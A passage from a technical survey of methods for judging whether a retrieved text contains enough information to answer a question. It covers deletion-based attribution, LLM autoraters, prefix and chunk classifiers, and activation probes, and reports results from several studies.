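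Another question is where the Broncos practiced for the Super Bowl. According to the passage, the Panthers practiced at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. "Broncos" was the first word removed. Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but DrQA still answered "Stanford University" with about the same confidence. The word's low score correctly reflected how little DrQA used it, but the word is still necessary to answer the question.

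The likely reason is that DrQA had trained only on complete, answerable questions. It had no way to abstain and no training examples that would have taught it to be less confident about fragments. Feng and colleagues then trained it further to spread its probability over many possible answers when it received such a fragment. Formally, they maximized

Σ ln *p*(correct answer | full input) + λ Σ *H*(answer | shortened input),

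where *H* is the entropy of the model's answer distribution, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly, and λ sets how much the second term counts. Accuracy on full questions stayed about the same (77.4% before and 78.0% after), while the average shortened question grew to 5.0 words. The question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", and confidence fell to 0.52. Training on randomly shortened questions of the same length did not help, so the choice of fragments mattered.

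DrQA is far smaller and more specialized than today's language models, so its confidence on fragments is mainly of historical interest. But the distinction between the information a model uses and the information a question requires applies to any model.

### Learning which tokens can be masked

Searching for the smallest input that keeps the answer has another weakness, which De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) call hindsight bias in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* The model may have used a token even if removing it leaves the output unchanged. They trained a small network to decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. For 8, 3, 8, 1, 8, the right answer is yes, and it is still yes if only one 8 remains, so an exhaustive search finds that a single 8 is enough. But the network was right on more than 99% of test sequences, so it must have counted both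 digits.

Their alternative, DiffMask, trains a small classifier to predict which tokens the model can do without. The classifier reads the model's activations up to a chosen layer and outputs a value *z*ᵢ for each token, which is 1 to keep the token and 0 to mask it. Masking replaces the token's input vector *x*ᵢ with a learned vector *b*, which is the same for every token:

*x̂*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + (1 − *z*ᵢ)*b*.

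The program then runs the model on the masked input and compares the new output distribution *ŷ* with the original *y*. The classifier's aim is to keep as few tokens as possible while the difference between the outputs, *D*(*y*‖*ŷ*), stays below a small margin *m*. Training combines the two requirements into one objective:

max over λ ≥ 0, min over *φ* and *b*, of Σ [ (number of tokens kept) + λ(*D*(*y*‖*ŷ*) − *m*) ].

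The sum runs over all training inputs, and *φ* stands for the classifier's parameters. λ is the weight of the penalty for changing the output. It rises when the difference exceeds the margin and falls when the difference is below the margin, which allows more masking. Gradient descent can't optimize a token count directly, so during training the classifier outputs probabilities, and masks are sampled from them. Training does not change the model under study.

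The classifier has to decide which tokens to mask from the activations alone, without testing a deletion first. This makes it harder for it to drop a token just because the answer happens to stay the same without it. In the digit-counting network, a classifier given only the input vectors kept every digit. A classifier also given the next layer, where the network had combined the digits with the question, kept all the 8s and 1s and masked the rest.

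De Cao and colleagues also applied DiffMask to a 24-layer version of BERT that answered the question about the Broncos. The passage mentions that the team stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott. The classifier identified the hotel as irrelevant only when it was given activations from layers 13–16.

DiffMask finds tokens that are enough to reproduce the model's output, even if that output is wrong or comes from knowledge stored in the model's parameters. It therefore cannot show by itself whether the text is sufficient. It also needs access to the model's activations and a separate training run for each model.

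### Getting the scores with fewer runs

Computing a leave-one-out score for every sentence in a 2,000-sentence context takes 2,001 runs. *AttriBoT* reduces the computation by using a smaller model for some of the scoring, or by scoring groups of units first and then examining only the highest-scoring groups. Both methods make the scores less accurate.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues predict the effect of deletions from attention weights, which the model computes anyway. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, and each head has its own weights for how much it draws on every earlier token. Averaging over all heads predicts the effect of deletions well for some models but badly for others, so their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 random deletions each, or about 64,000 runs. After that, scoring a new answer took less than half the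 time of a single run. The scores were about as good as those from fitting a new linear model to each example, which takes at least 32 runs. When the researchers used AT2 to remove less important passages from HotpotQA questions, the models' answers improved.

These methods don't guarantee that the estimated scores are close to the true ones. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) provide such a guarantee, under certain conditions, in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*. They treat each deletion as gradual, with a weight that runs from 0 (the unit is fully present) to 1 (it is gone). A single backward pass, the calculation used to train neural networks, shows how quickly the answer's log-probability starts to change as each unit fades. These rates would determine every leave-one-out score if the change were linear, but it usually curves, so the algorithm also estimates the curvature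 by changing many weights at once in random directions. It then deletes the units with the most uncertain estimates one at a time to measure their effects directly.

To estimate all the scores to within an error proportional to ε, the algorithm needs on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε calls to the model, however long the prompt is. This guarantee holds if the model is stable, meaning roughly that the higher-order terms of the curve shrink quickly. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. However, each call takes more computation than an ordinary run, and the proof's constants are large. With ε = 0.01, the guarantee requires tens of thousands of calls, so the algorithm is guaranteed to save computation only on very long inputs.

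The small proof-of-concept experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and 12 short texts. One text says that a ceramic coating turns blue when heated, and the question asks for the color. The algorithm correctly identified this text as the most influential and measured its score by direct deletion, so the approximation was tested only on the 11 irrelevant texts. The researchers note that deleting each text in turn might be faster with so few texts. Even perfectly estimated leave-one-out scores would be zero for two redundant passages.

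### When the model can answer from memory

Parametric knowledge can act like a redundant passage that can't be removed from the input. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a documentation page saying that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a software library. If the model learned this in training, removing the page barely changes its answer, so the page gets a low score even though it fully supports the answer.

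To test how much this matters, they trained models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Three of the six passages supplied with each question came from this collection and three did not. Four attribution methods ranked the passages before and after the training. Agreement between the before and after rankings was only 0.34–0.56, where 1 means identical. Scores based on the answer's log-probability generally fell, as expected if the model now relied less on the passages. Some of the change in ranking may have other causes, since further training alters more than the facts a model has stored. When the scores were used to tell which passages came from the training collection, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

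In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested directly whether answers came from the passages or from memory. They replaced a value in the passages, usually a year, with a false one and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory. When they shifted the year by 18 to 40 years, the share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

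Models thus usually follow the text even when they could answer without it. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports this. When both the context and the model's memory contained the answer, a probe trained on the model's activations attributed 87.1% of answers to the context.

Leave-one-out scores did poorly at distinguishing answers drawn from the passage from answers drawn from the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67 for these scores across six models, and 0.51 for ContextCite on the one model they tried it on. Deleting a passage removes its support for the answer without supporting a different one, so the model can fall back on memory or another passage. Replacing a value in the passage with a false one does support a different answer, so the model has to choose between the passage and its memory.

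Measuring how much the context changed the model's prediction at the token where the value appears worked better, with an average AUROC of 0.79. But this mostly measures whether the model could have answered from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any context for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of them.

### Side effects of changing the text

An edit can also affect the output for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the year in the body of each passage but not in its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could therefore give the year as 2029 in the text, and a model that took 2016 from the title seemed to be answering from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

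Qwen2.5-7B also relied on memory more often when the change was larger. It did so in 4.6% of cases when the year was changed by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when it was changed by 120 to 200. In about a quarter of all cases, the larger Qwen2.5-14B reported the false value but also gave the true one and objected to the source.

Deleting a word can also lower an answer's probability by making the sentence ungrammatical, even if the word was irrelevant. Atanasova and colleagues reduced this risk by removing only grammatically optional parts of a sentence. In their data, just 28 of the 1,000 unanimous changes of verdict followed a deletion that people considered harmless. Methods that delete single tokens lack this protection, so it helps to compare each score with the effect of deleting a similar token that is clearly irrelevant.

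## Classifying a text as sufficient, as a whole or piece by piece

Deleting parts of an input takes many runs and mainly shows what one model relies on. Another method is to give a language model the text and the question and ask it whether the text has enough information to answer the question. This can take just one run, and it doesn't require a known answer or access to token probabilities.

### One verdict on the whole text

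Joren and colleagues built a classifier of this kind, which they call an autorater, by writing a prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. The model must output 1 if a reader could infer the answer from the context and 0 otherwise. Before giving this verdict, it breaks the original question into smaller ones, covering any assumptions and arithmetic, and answers them one by one. The prompt also includes the date the question was asked, which matters when the question is, for example, whether there is a total eclipse "this year".

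The prompt contains one worked example, with the question of what year the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. According to the context, the British Railways Board published the booklet and operated from 1963 to 2001. The model explanation combines the two facts and gives the verdict 1.

Joren and colleagues tested the autorater on their 115 hand-labeled pairs. To make the pairs difficult, they had included insufficient contexts that were closely related to the question and often named the person or thing it asked about. They compared the autorater with FLAMe, a smaller model trained to evaluate text, and with two methods that need the correct answer. TRUE-NLI checks whether the context entails that answer, and the simplest method searches the context for the answer's exact words. The error counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

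| Method | Accuracy (%) | Sufficient contexts missed (of 62) | Insufficient contexts accepted (of 53) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the example | 93.0 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, without the example | 87.0 | 8 | 7 |
| FLAMe | 87.8 | 4 | 10 |
| TRUE-NLI, given the answer | 82.6 | 17 | 3 |
| Search for the answer | 80.9 | 15 | 7 |

With 115 cases, an accuracy of 93% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 87% to 96%. Adding one example to the prompt raised the number of correct verdicts by seven, so the prompt's wording matters about as much as the choice between these two models.

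TRUE-NLI's many misses aren't necessarily reading errors, because a sufficient context may support a plausible answer other than the one in the answer key. The researchers chose TRUE-NLI's cut-off to maximize F1 on these same 115 cases, which gave it a small advantage.

Searching a text for the answer can also cause errors. A search for "13 August 1896" misses a text that gives the date as "August 13, 1896". A search can also find the right words in a text that doesn't answer the question, as when the answer is New York and the text mentions New York only as the birthplace of Bob's mother.

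The 93% does not hold for questions with several steps. The autorater labeled 55% of a sample of answerable MuSiQue questions insufficient, although the dataset's builders had supplied every supporting paragraph. Raising the context limit from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens made almost no difference, so truncation doesn't explain this. Some of the paragraphs may leave a link unstated, as with Ye Rongguang's county of birth, but the autorater probably also rejects many chains of facts that it should accept. When Jain and Garimella gave the same prompt to GPT-4o, its accuracy was 84% on HotpotQA and 59% on the full version of MuSiQue, where guessing would get 50%.

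### Judging each chunk separately

A long document may not fit into the classifier's input, or may cost too much to process with a large model. FLAMe has a small input limit, so Joren and colleagues cut each context into chunks of 1,600 tokens, asked FLAMe about each chunk, and counted the context as sufficient if any chunk was. (They later combined these verdicts with the answering model's own confidence to decide when to abstain.)

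This rule works if one chunk contains everything needed to answer the question. It fails if the necessary facts are split between chunks. For the question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", one chunk might identify Sam Nujoma as the first president and another might name his successor. Neither chunk is sufficient alone, so a classifier that judges each chunk correctly will reject both, and the rule will wrongly label the whole context insufficient. Overlapping chunks help only if the two facts are close together in the text.

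False alarms cause the opposite error. If a classifier wrongly accepts an insufficient chunk with probability *α*, and its errors on *n* chunks are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one is

1 − (1 − *α*)ⁿ.

With *α* = 0.05 and ten chunks, the classifier would wrongly accept 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of insufficient documents if its errors were independent. Errors on chunks of the same document are probably correlated, for instance because a misleading name appears in several of them, which would make the rate somewhat lower. To keep the rate for whole documents at 5% with independent errors, the classifier could wrongly accept only about 0.5% of insufficient chunks, and a cut-off that strict would make it miss more sufficient ones.

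As expected, FLAMe missed as few sufficient contexts as Gemini 1.5 Pro but accepted ten insufficient ones, compared with Gemini's four. FLAMe's smaller size may also explain the difference, since the researchers did not run Gemini on chunks or FLAMe on whole texts.

A chunk can also look sufficient only because the classifier isn't given the rest of the document. If one chunk dates an event to January 2015 and another dates it to January 2007, each gives a definite answer, but together they are insufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition because they contradict each other.

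### Judging a growing prefix

Another approach is to add each new chunk to the ones before it and judge the accumulated text. Facts from different chunks can then be combined, and reading can stop as soon as the text is sufficient. *Knowing When to Stop* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this dynamic context cutoff and uses it mainly to save computation.

They divided each context into ten equal parts *s*₁, …, *s*₁₀, and defined the prefix *C*ᵢ as the first *i* parts joined together. After each part, a classifier computes a confidence *S*(*C*ᵢ) that the prefix is sufficient. The system stops at the first *i* for which

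*S*(*C*ᵢ) ≥ *τ*,

and answers from that prefix. A higher threshold *τ* means reading more before stopping. If no prefix reaches the threshold, the system reads everything and answers anyway. The growing prefix costs little extra to process, because the model keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens and computes only those for the new part.

The classifier does not read the text itself. It uses the output vectors of a few attention heads in the model that will answer the question. For each head, the researchers trained a simple classifier

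*p* = σ(*θ* · *x*),

where *x* is the head's output vector, *θ* is a learned vector of weights and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. They kept the five heads whose classifiers did best on held-out examples. They then trained eight small classifiers on these heads and averaged the four best. In the smallest model, the most useful heads were mainly in the middle layers.

The training labels came from the position of the information needed for the answer. A prefix counts as sufficient once it includes the last necessary piece. The researchers used six datasets, including SQuAD, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and spread the position of this last piece evenly over the context, so about half of the prefixes were sufficient. They compared their classifiers with simply asking the model after each part whether it had enough information:

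| Model | F1, asking the model | F1, attention heads | Answers correct, full context (%) | Answers correct, with cutoff (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 52.6 | 88.3 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 69.7 | 89.8 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.3 | 87.2 | 44.0 | 46.3 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 83.1 | 91.1 | 56.1 | 59.5 |

A separate language model fine-tuned to classify prefixes reached an F1 of 79.5. These scores are less impressive than they look, because always answering "sufficient" gives an F1 of about 67 when half of the prefixes are sufficient. The length of the prefix also helps predict sufficiency. If the last necessary piece is equally likely to be anywhere in the context, a detector that ignores the text and classifies every prefix containing at least 40% of the context as sufficient gets an F1 of about 78. The classifiers don't receive this percentage, but they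 could partly infer it because contexts from the same dataset often have similar lengths. The attention heads do better than this baseline, while the fine-tuned model and the self-assessment of Qwen2.5-14B barely match it.

Averaged over the four models, the cutoff raised the share of correct answers from 37.9% to 39.2%, the 3.4% relative improvement that Xie and colleagues report. The gain came from the two larger models, probably because stopping early left out some distracting text. The system read about three-quarters of the context, a 1.33-fold reduction in tokens. A perfect classifier would have stopped after a little more than half, so this one usually read further than necessary.

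On versions of the datasets with up to about 40,000 tokens, accuracy was 30.3% with the full context and 30.8% with the cutoff. The cutoff reduced the average time per question for Qwen2.5-14B from 9.0 to 8.1 seconds. Prompting the model itself to judge whether the text was sufficient took 10.5 seconds, longer than processing the full context. Checking after every sentence instead of after every tenth of the text raised the F1 score from 88.3 to 96.8 in one comparison, but the extra checks made it impractical.

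False alarms can accumulate here too, because the classifier has nine chances to stop too early if the decisive fact is in the last tenth. A classifier that stops also misses any later passage that corrects or contradicts an earlier one. Every full context in these tests contained the answer, so the tests measured how well the classifiers locate the point where a text becomes sufficient, but not whether they would recognize a document that never contains enough information.

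### Asking what is missing

Jain and Garimella ask the model what information is missing and then check whether it really is missing, because a search program can't use a yes/no verdict to decide what to look for next. They call the method Identify-then-Verify.

First, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gets the question and context five times and describes what is missing each time. Sampling makes the descriptions vary, and the verdicts on whether the context is sufficient can conflict. For example, the model was asked how much Metallica earned from a tour, given a text stating that the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to that tour. It accepted the figure in one run, but in another it responded that the text doesn't separate tour income from the band's other income. The share of questions with conflicting verdicts levelled off after about four runs, so the researchers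 chose five.

A majority vote doesn't work on free text, because "the year isn't mentioned" and "the date is missing" express the same idea in different words. A second program therefore turns each description into a vector *v* that represents its meaning, and selects the description *i* with the highest average similarity to the others:

maximize over *i*: ¼ Σ_{*j* ≠ *i*} cos(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ).

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and lower for less similar ones. If three of the five descriptions are about a missing date and the other two are about unrelated details, the method will normally pick one of the three. If none is similar enough to the rest, the system can default to "insufficient".

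Finally, GPT-4o searches the context for the information listed as missing in the selected description. The context counts as sufficient if GPT-4o finds that information and insufficient if it doesn't. This step corrected up to 37% of the errors that remained after the first two steps. But it can wrongly classify a context as sufficient, because the context may contain that information and still lack something else needed to answer the question.

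Jain and Garimella compared the method with the autorater prompt and with MIGRES, which has a model try to answer and treats "unanswerable" as a verdict of insufficient. Both used a single prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | Autorater prompt | MIGRES | Identify-then-Verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 84.0 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| MuSiQue, full version | 59.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 |
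| Questions about BBC articles | 63.9 | 66.9 | 78.8 |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 59.5 | 58.2 | 69.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 69.5 |
| FaithEval | 78.1 | 69.0 | 57.6 |

The largest gain, 15 percentage points over the autorater prompt, was on the BBC articles, where many questions require inference. This set has only 264 questions, so the gain amounts to about 39 of them. On HotpotQA, where the task is mostly checking whether particular facts are present, the extra steps made little difference.

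The losses on SQuAD 2.0 and FaithEval come largely from how much inference the final check allows. GPT-4o had instructions to accept paraphrases and reasonable inferences. One FaithEval question asks who owns the rail lines in the Australian state of Victoria. The dataset's builders had removed the information that the government owns them, but the text still lists the companies that run the trains. GPT-4o inferred that these companies own or control the lines, a poor inference, since train operators often use track that somebody else owns. In another case, a text says that a chief executive will step down "next year", and the question asks when. GPT-4o accepted this, applying a looser standard than the benchmark, which requires a precise date.

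When Jain and Garimella told GPT-4o to accept only explicit statements, the method slightly overtook the autorater prompt on SQuAD 2.0, and its accuracy on FaithEval rose from 57.6% to 90.2%. But the part of FaithEval they used contains only questions whose answers had been removed from the text, so a detector that labeled every text "insufficient" would score 100%. The 90.2% is therefore little evidence that the strict version can recognize a sufficient text. They also report no strict results for the BBC or Reddit questions, where refusing all inference might cancel the gains.

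A deployed system would have to choose its standard in advance. A lawyer checking whether a contract states a deadline needs the strict standard, while the lenient one suits a reader who wants to know why negotiations failed.

### Whether models notice that text is missing

Identify-then-Verify depends on a model's ability to notice a gap. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *AbsenceBench* by giving a model a complete poem and a copy with about 10% of the lines removed, then asking it to list the missing lines. They did the same with number sequences and proposed software changes. A short program could solve these tasks perfectly by comparing the two versions.

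Of the 14 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on was the best at finding the removed lines, with an average F1 of 71.2. GPT-4o had 42.0, and no model exceeded 40.0 on the software changes. When the researchers inserted lines instead of removing them, three models had F1 scores of about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on software. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and must have stood out among lines of verse or code.

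Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the attention mechanism. Attention draws information from tokens in the input, and a deleted line leaves no token. To test this, they put the words "missing line" at each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average F1 rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and its score on software changes rose from 35.7 to 64.9. The result fits their explanation, but the markers also show exactly where to look and how many lines to find, which would make the task easier for any reader.

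Newer studies found a similar imbalance in tasks that no program could solve by comparing two texts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied notes that AI systems write from recordings of medical consultations. They paired correct notes with flawed versions. In 293 pairs the flawed note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contained an added or altered fact. A language model acting as judge read the transcript and scored each note. The researchers measured how often the flawed note scored lower than the correct one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Across eight versions of the judge, this rate was 0.79–0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50–0.63 for omissions.

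Judging a single note was even harder. The best judge that gave numerical scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete notes. Changing the wording of the prompt or averaging eight verdicts mostly changed how often the judge flagged notes, without making it much better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones.

The system did better when it first listed the facts established in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and only 2.7% of the complete ones, and it named the missing fact. A single prompt that told the model to do both steps at once flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. Both methods missed most omissions. When Fox and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning, the single prompt scored 0.55 on the pairs with omissions, close to guessing.

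The procedure replaces the open question of whether anything is missing with a series of closed questions about specific facts. The autorater prompt similarly makes the model list smaller questions before giving a verdict. This is easier for sufficiency judgments, because the user's question limits what the text needs to contain, whereas a medical note could omit any of dozens of facts.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance in lists of acceptable answers. Models reviewing such lists detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. The researchers also compared how well models judged single items with how well they wrote out a complete list, such as all the words in a given set that contain a double letter. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, scored 0.26 higher at judging than at listing on the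 F1 scale (from 0 to 1). With reasoning, the gap was only 0.01. When a clear rule defines what belongs on the list, a model with time to check each item can apparently avoid most omissions.

Noticing that information is missing is also different from declining to answer. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) deleted clues needed to solve linguistic puzzles. The three models tested almost never abstained, despite instructions to do so when the context was insufficient.

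### Sufficient but false

A sufficient text can still be false, like the CERN passage about room 404. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) compared this case with missing information. One question asks who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You". The original passage names Tami Lynn, and the altered passage differs only in naming Anne Archer instead.

Setiawan took 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and supplied five passages with every question. In the supportive condition, all five passages supported the correct answer, with passages repeated where necessary. In a degraded condition, two of the five were distractors. In the missing condition, all five were distractors. In the misleading condition, one passage had a false answer in place of the true one, and the other four were distractors. A program could make this replacement cleanly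 for 532 of the 1,000 questions. The models were Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, all small and compressed enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

When told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of the questions in the missing condition. In the misleading condition they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% for Phi-4-mini on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. Of these answers, 63% repeated the inserted falsehood and 3% were correct. Setiawan also tried other instructions and two additional checks:

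| Instruction or check | Answered, misleading passage (%) | Answered, supportive passages (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer from the context | 58.2 | 91.7 |
| Abstain if the context is insufficient | 41.6 | 79.3 |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8 | 78.5 |
| Abstain if the model's answer from memory differs | 13.3 | 33.4 |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the answer from memory | 14.0 | 54.7 |

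Reasoning about sufficiency helped little, as one would expect, since the altered passage about the singer still gives a definite answer. A model that calls the passage sufficient has judged correctly. Setiawan counts every answer in the misleading condition as a failure, so the condition tests whether models detect falsehood, even though they were instructed only to check for missing information.

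The last two checks compare the passages with the information in the model's memory. They prevented most of the misleading answers, but the first also made the models abstain on half of the questions they had answered correctly from supportive passages, and the second on 31%. Neither helps when the model's memory contains the same wrong answer as the passage. Both checks are limited because these models had little information about the subjects in memory. Without any passages, they answered only 12% of the altered questions correctly, so they usually could not detect that the name was false.

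When told to abstain if necessary, the models answered an average of 20% of questions with misleading contexts on HotpotQA, compared with 63% on Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that a replaced name is easier to notice in a two-step question because it no longer fits the other facts. A simpler possible explanation is that the models abstained because a fact was missing. HotpotQA questions normally need two supporting passages, and the misleading condition contained only the altered one, so many of these contexts were insufficient as well as false.

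Larger models might recognize from memory that more of the false answers are false, but memory would not help with recent events or private documents. For those, a system needs a second, independent source. Setiawan deliberately left out such a source, so none of the other four passages contained the true answer.

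## Reading sufficiency from the model's internal activations

Asking a model whether a text is sufficient only tests what the model writes. Its activations may already differ between sufficient and insufficient texts before it writes anything. To test this, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts whether the text answers the question. Xie and colleagues' cutoff used such probes on a few attention heads. A probe adds almost no computation, because the model produces the activations anyway. But training one requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide.

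### How a model can register a gap and still answer

A model can detect that a passage lacks a fact and still answer if neither training nor the prompt has made abstaining likely enough.

As an invented example, let *p* be the probability that the model abstains, and suppose the log-odds of abstaining, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are −6 when the passage contains the answer and −3 when it doesn't. The probabilities are then 0.2% and 4.7%. The model nearly always answers in both cases, but anyone who could measure the log-odds could tell the two passages apart. Now suppose a prompt permitting abstention adds 4 to both values. The probabilities become 12% and 73%, so the difference is now visible in the model's behavior, even though the prompt added no information about the passage.

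### The first demonstration

Slobodkin and colleagues looked for such a hidden difference in three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters. They recorded the last layer's vector at the first generated token for 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions from each dataset. They then trained a logistic regression to predict which questions were unanswerable, using the same kind of simple classifier as Xie and colleagues' probes.

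They also counted how often the models themselves abstained, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that mentioned the option. The table gives F1 for detecting unanswerable questions on SQuAD 2.0 / Natural Questions / MuSiQue:

| Model | Model's replies, ordinary prompt | Model's replies, abstaining allowed | Classifier, ordinary prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 37.3 / 5.7 / 8.2 | 91.5 / 85.6 / 74.7 | 89.9 / 86.1 / 77.5 |
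| Flan-UL2 | 46.3 / 13.8 / 6.8 | 92.3 / 83.9 / 67.3 | 90.4 / 87.3 / 78.3 |
| OPT-IML | 43.9 / 21.8 / 17.1 | 85.4 / 85.3 / 54.1 | 82.8 / 85.5 / 75.5 |

With the ordinary prompt, the models answered most of the unanswerable questions, but the classifier's F1 was above 75% for every model and dataset. Mentioning the option to abstain raised the models' own F1 by up to 80 points but made their answers to answerable questions about 8% worse on average.

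The classifier's scores on Natural Questions are less impressive than they look. About 69% of its test questions were unanswerable, so labelling every question "unanswerable" would give an F1 of 82%, only 4 to 6 points below the classifier's. Doing the same would give 67% on SQuAD 2.0 and 57% on MuSiQue, where the classifier scored much higher than this baseline.

Once the prompt allowed the models to abstain, their replies were about as accurate as the classifier on SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions. The classifier kept an advantage of 3 to 21 points on MuSiQue, where a model has to combine information from several paragraphs.

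The models' lower-ranked answers also showed signs of the difference. Beam search generates text by keeping several of the most probable answers instead of only one. When Flan-UL2 kept three on SQuAD 2.0, its top answers had an F1 of 50.1. Counting an abstention anywhere among the three raised the F1 to 65.4. Abstaining was often the second or third choice, as one would expect if the model had detected that information was missing but still ranked an answer higher.

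Slobodkin and colleagues then altered the last layer's vectors just enough that no linear classifier could separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Flan-UL2's F1 for abstaining fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so the erased information did affect its output. This is not very surprising, because the model computes its next-token scores directly from the last layer. The share of answerable questions that it answered exactly correctly also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the change affected more than abstention.

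### Finding a single direction

Lavi and colleagues replaced the trained classifier with a single direction in activation space. They prompted Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B to check whether the passage could answer the question and to reply "unanswerable" if it couldn't. Every prompt ends with the same few tokens, which mark the start of the model's reply. These tokens come after the passage and question, so their activations can reflect both.

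For each layer ℓ and each of these positions *p*, the researchers averaged the activations *h* over unanswerable examples and over answerable ones, and subtracted:

*v*(ℓ, *p*) = mean of *h*(ℓ, *p*) over unanswerable examples − mean of *h*(ℓ, *p*) over answerable examples.

This gives one candidate direction per layer and position. To choose among them, the researchers used a separate set of *K* examples. They added each candidate to the activation at its own layer and position, let the model finish its calculation, and recorded the probability *p*ᵢ that the reply to example *i* would start with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". The candidate's steering score is the average log-odds:

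ψ = (1/*K*) Σ ln(*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)).

If the probabilities for two examples are 0.9 and 0.5, the log-odds are 2.2 and 0, and the score is 1.1. The candidate with the highest score becomes *v*\*. It came from layer 16 of 32 in Llama for all four datasets, and from layer 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma.

To classify a new input, a program takes the activation *h* at the chosen layer and position and projects it onto the direction:

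φ = *h* · *v*\* / ‖*v*\*‖.

The input counts as unanswerable if φ exceeds a threshold τ.

Real activations have thousands of components, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose two answerable examples have activations (1, 0) and (3, 2), and two unanswerable ones have (4, 6) and (6, 4). The averages are (2, 1) and (5, 5), and subtracting the first from the second gives the direction (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). The answerable examples score 0.6 and 3.4, and the unanswerable ones 7.2 and 6.8, so a threshold of 5 separates them. A new input with activation (5, 1) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8, so it counts as answerable.

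With real data the scores overlap and no threshold is perfect. Lavi and colleagues chose the one that minimized

√((1 − TPR)² + FPR²),

where TPR is the share of unanswerable questions that the detector catches and FPR is the share of answerable questions that it wrongly flags.

### Scores on familiar data

On new questions from the dataset that supplied the direction, F1 averaged over the two classes and four datasets was 83.7% for Llama and 82.4% for Gemma. A logistic regression trained on the activations scored higher, at 86.5% and 87.8%. One advantage of the regression is that it can give little weight to components that vary widely within each class, whereas the direction depends only on the two class averages. On other datasets, the direction usually lost less accuracy than the regression.

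The direction's scores ranged from about 76% for Gemma on MuSiQue to 96% for Llama on RepLiQA. Combining two directions from different layers and positions barely helped.

In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish sufficient, insufficient and conflicting sets of documents. They started with 2,391 questions and replaced real names with invented ones so that the models couldn't answer from memory. Each question came with three alternative sets of five documents. The sufficient set had one supporting document and four distractors, and the insufficient set had five distractors. The conflicting set had the supporting document, a copy altered to give a different answer, and three distractors.

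The probes used one layer's activation at the last token of the prompt and classified 69–91% of the test cases correctly in 16 models, compared with 33% for guessing. The middle layers usually gave the best results. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 36%, so the probes were not relying on a few telltale words. But their task may have been easier than judging sufficiency. The three sets contain one, zero and two documents that closely match the question, so a probe could do well by counting the matches. Such a probe might not detect when an otherwise suitable document lacks one necessary fact.

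Huq and colleagues also compared the probes with prompts that told the model when to decline and when to report a conflict. The best prompt reached only 34% with Qwen3.5-9B, but 80% with the smaller and older Qwen3-4B. Most models could write only 64 tokens, and a program searched the reply for particular phrases. A model could therefore fail by using the wrong format or running out of space, so reading ability probably doesn't explain the gap. The one reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, could write 1,024 tokens, and its best prompt matched its probe at 82%.

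### Pushing the activations along the direction

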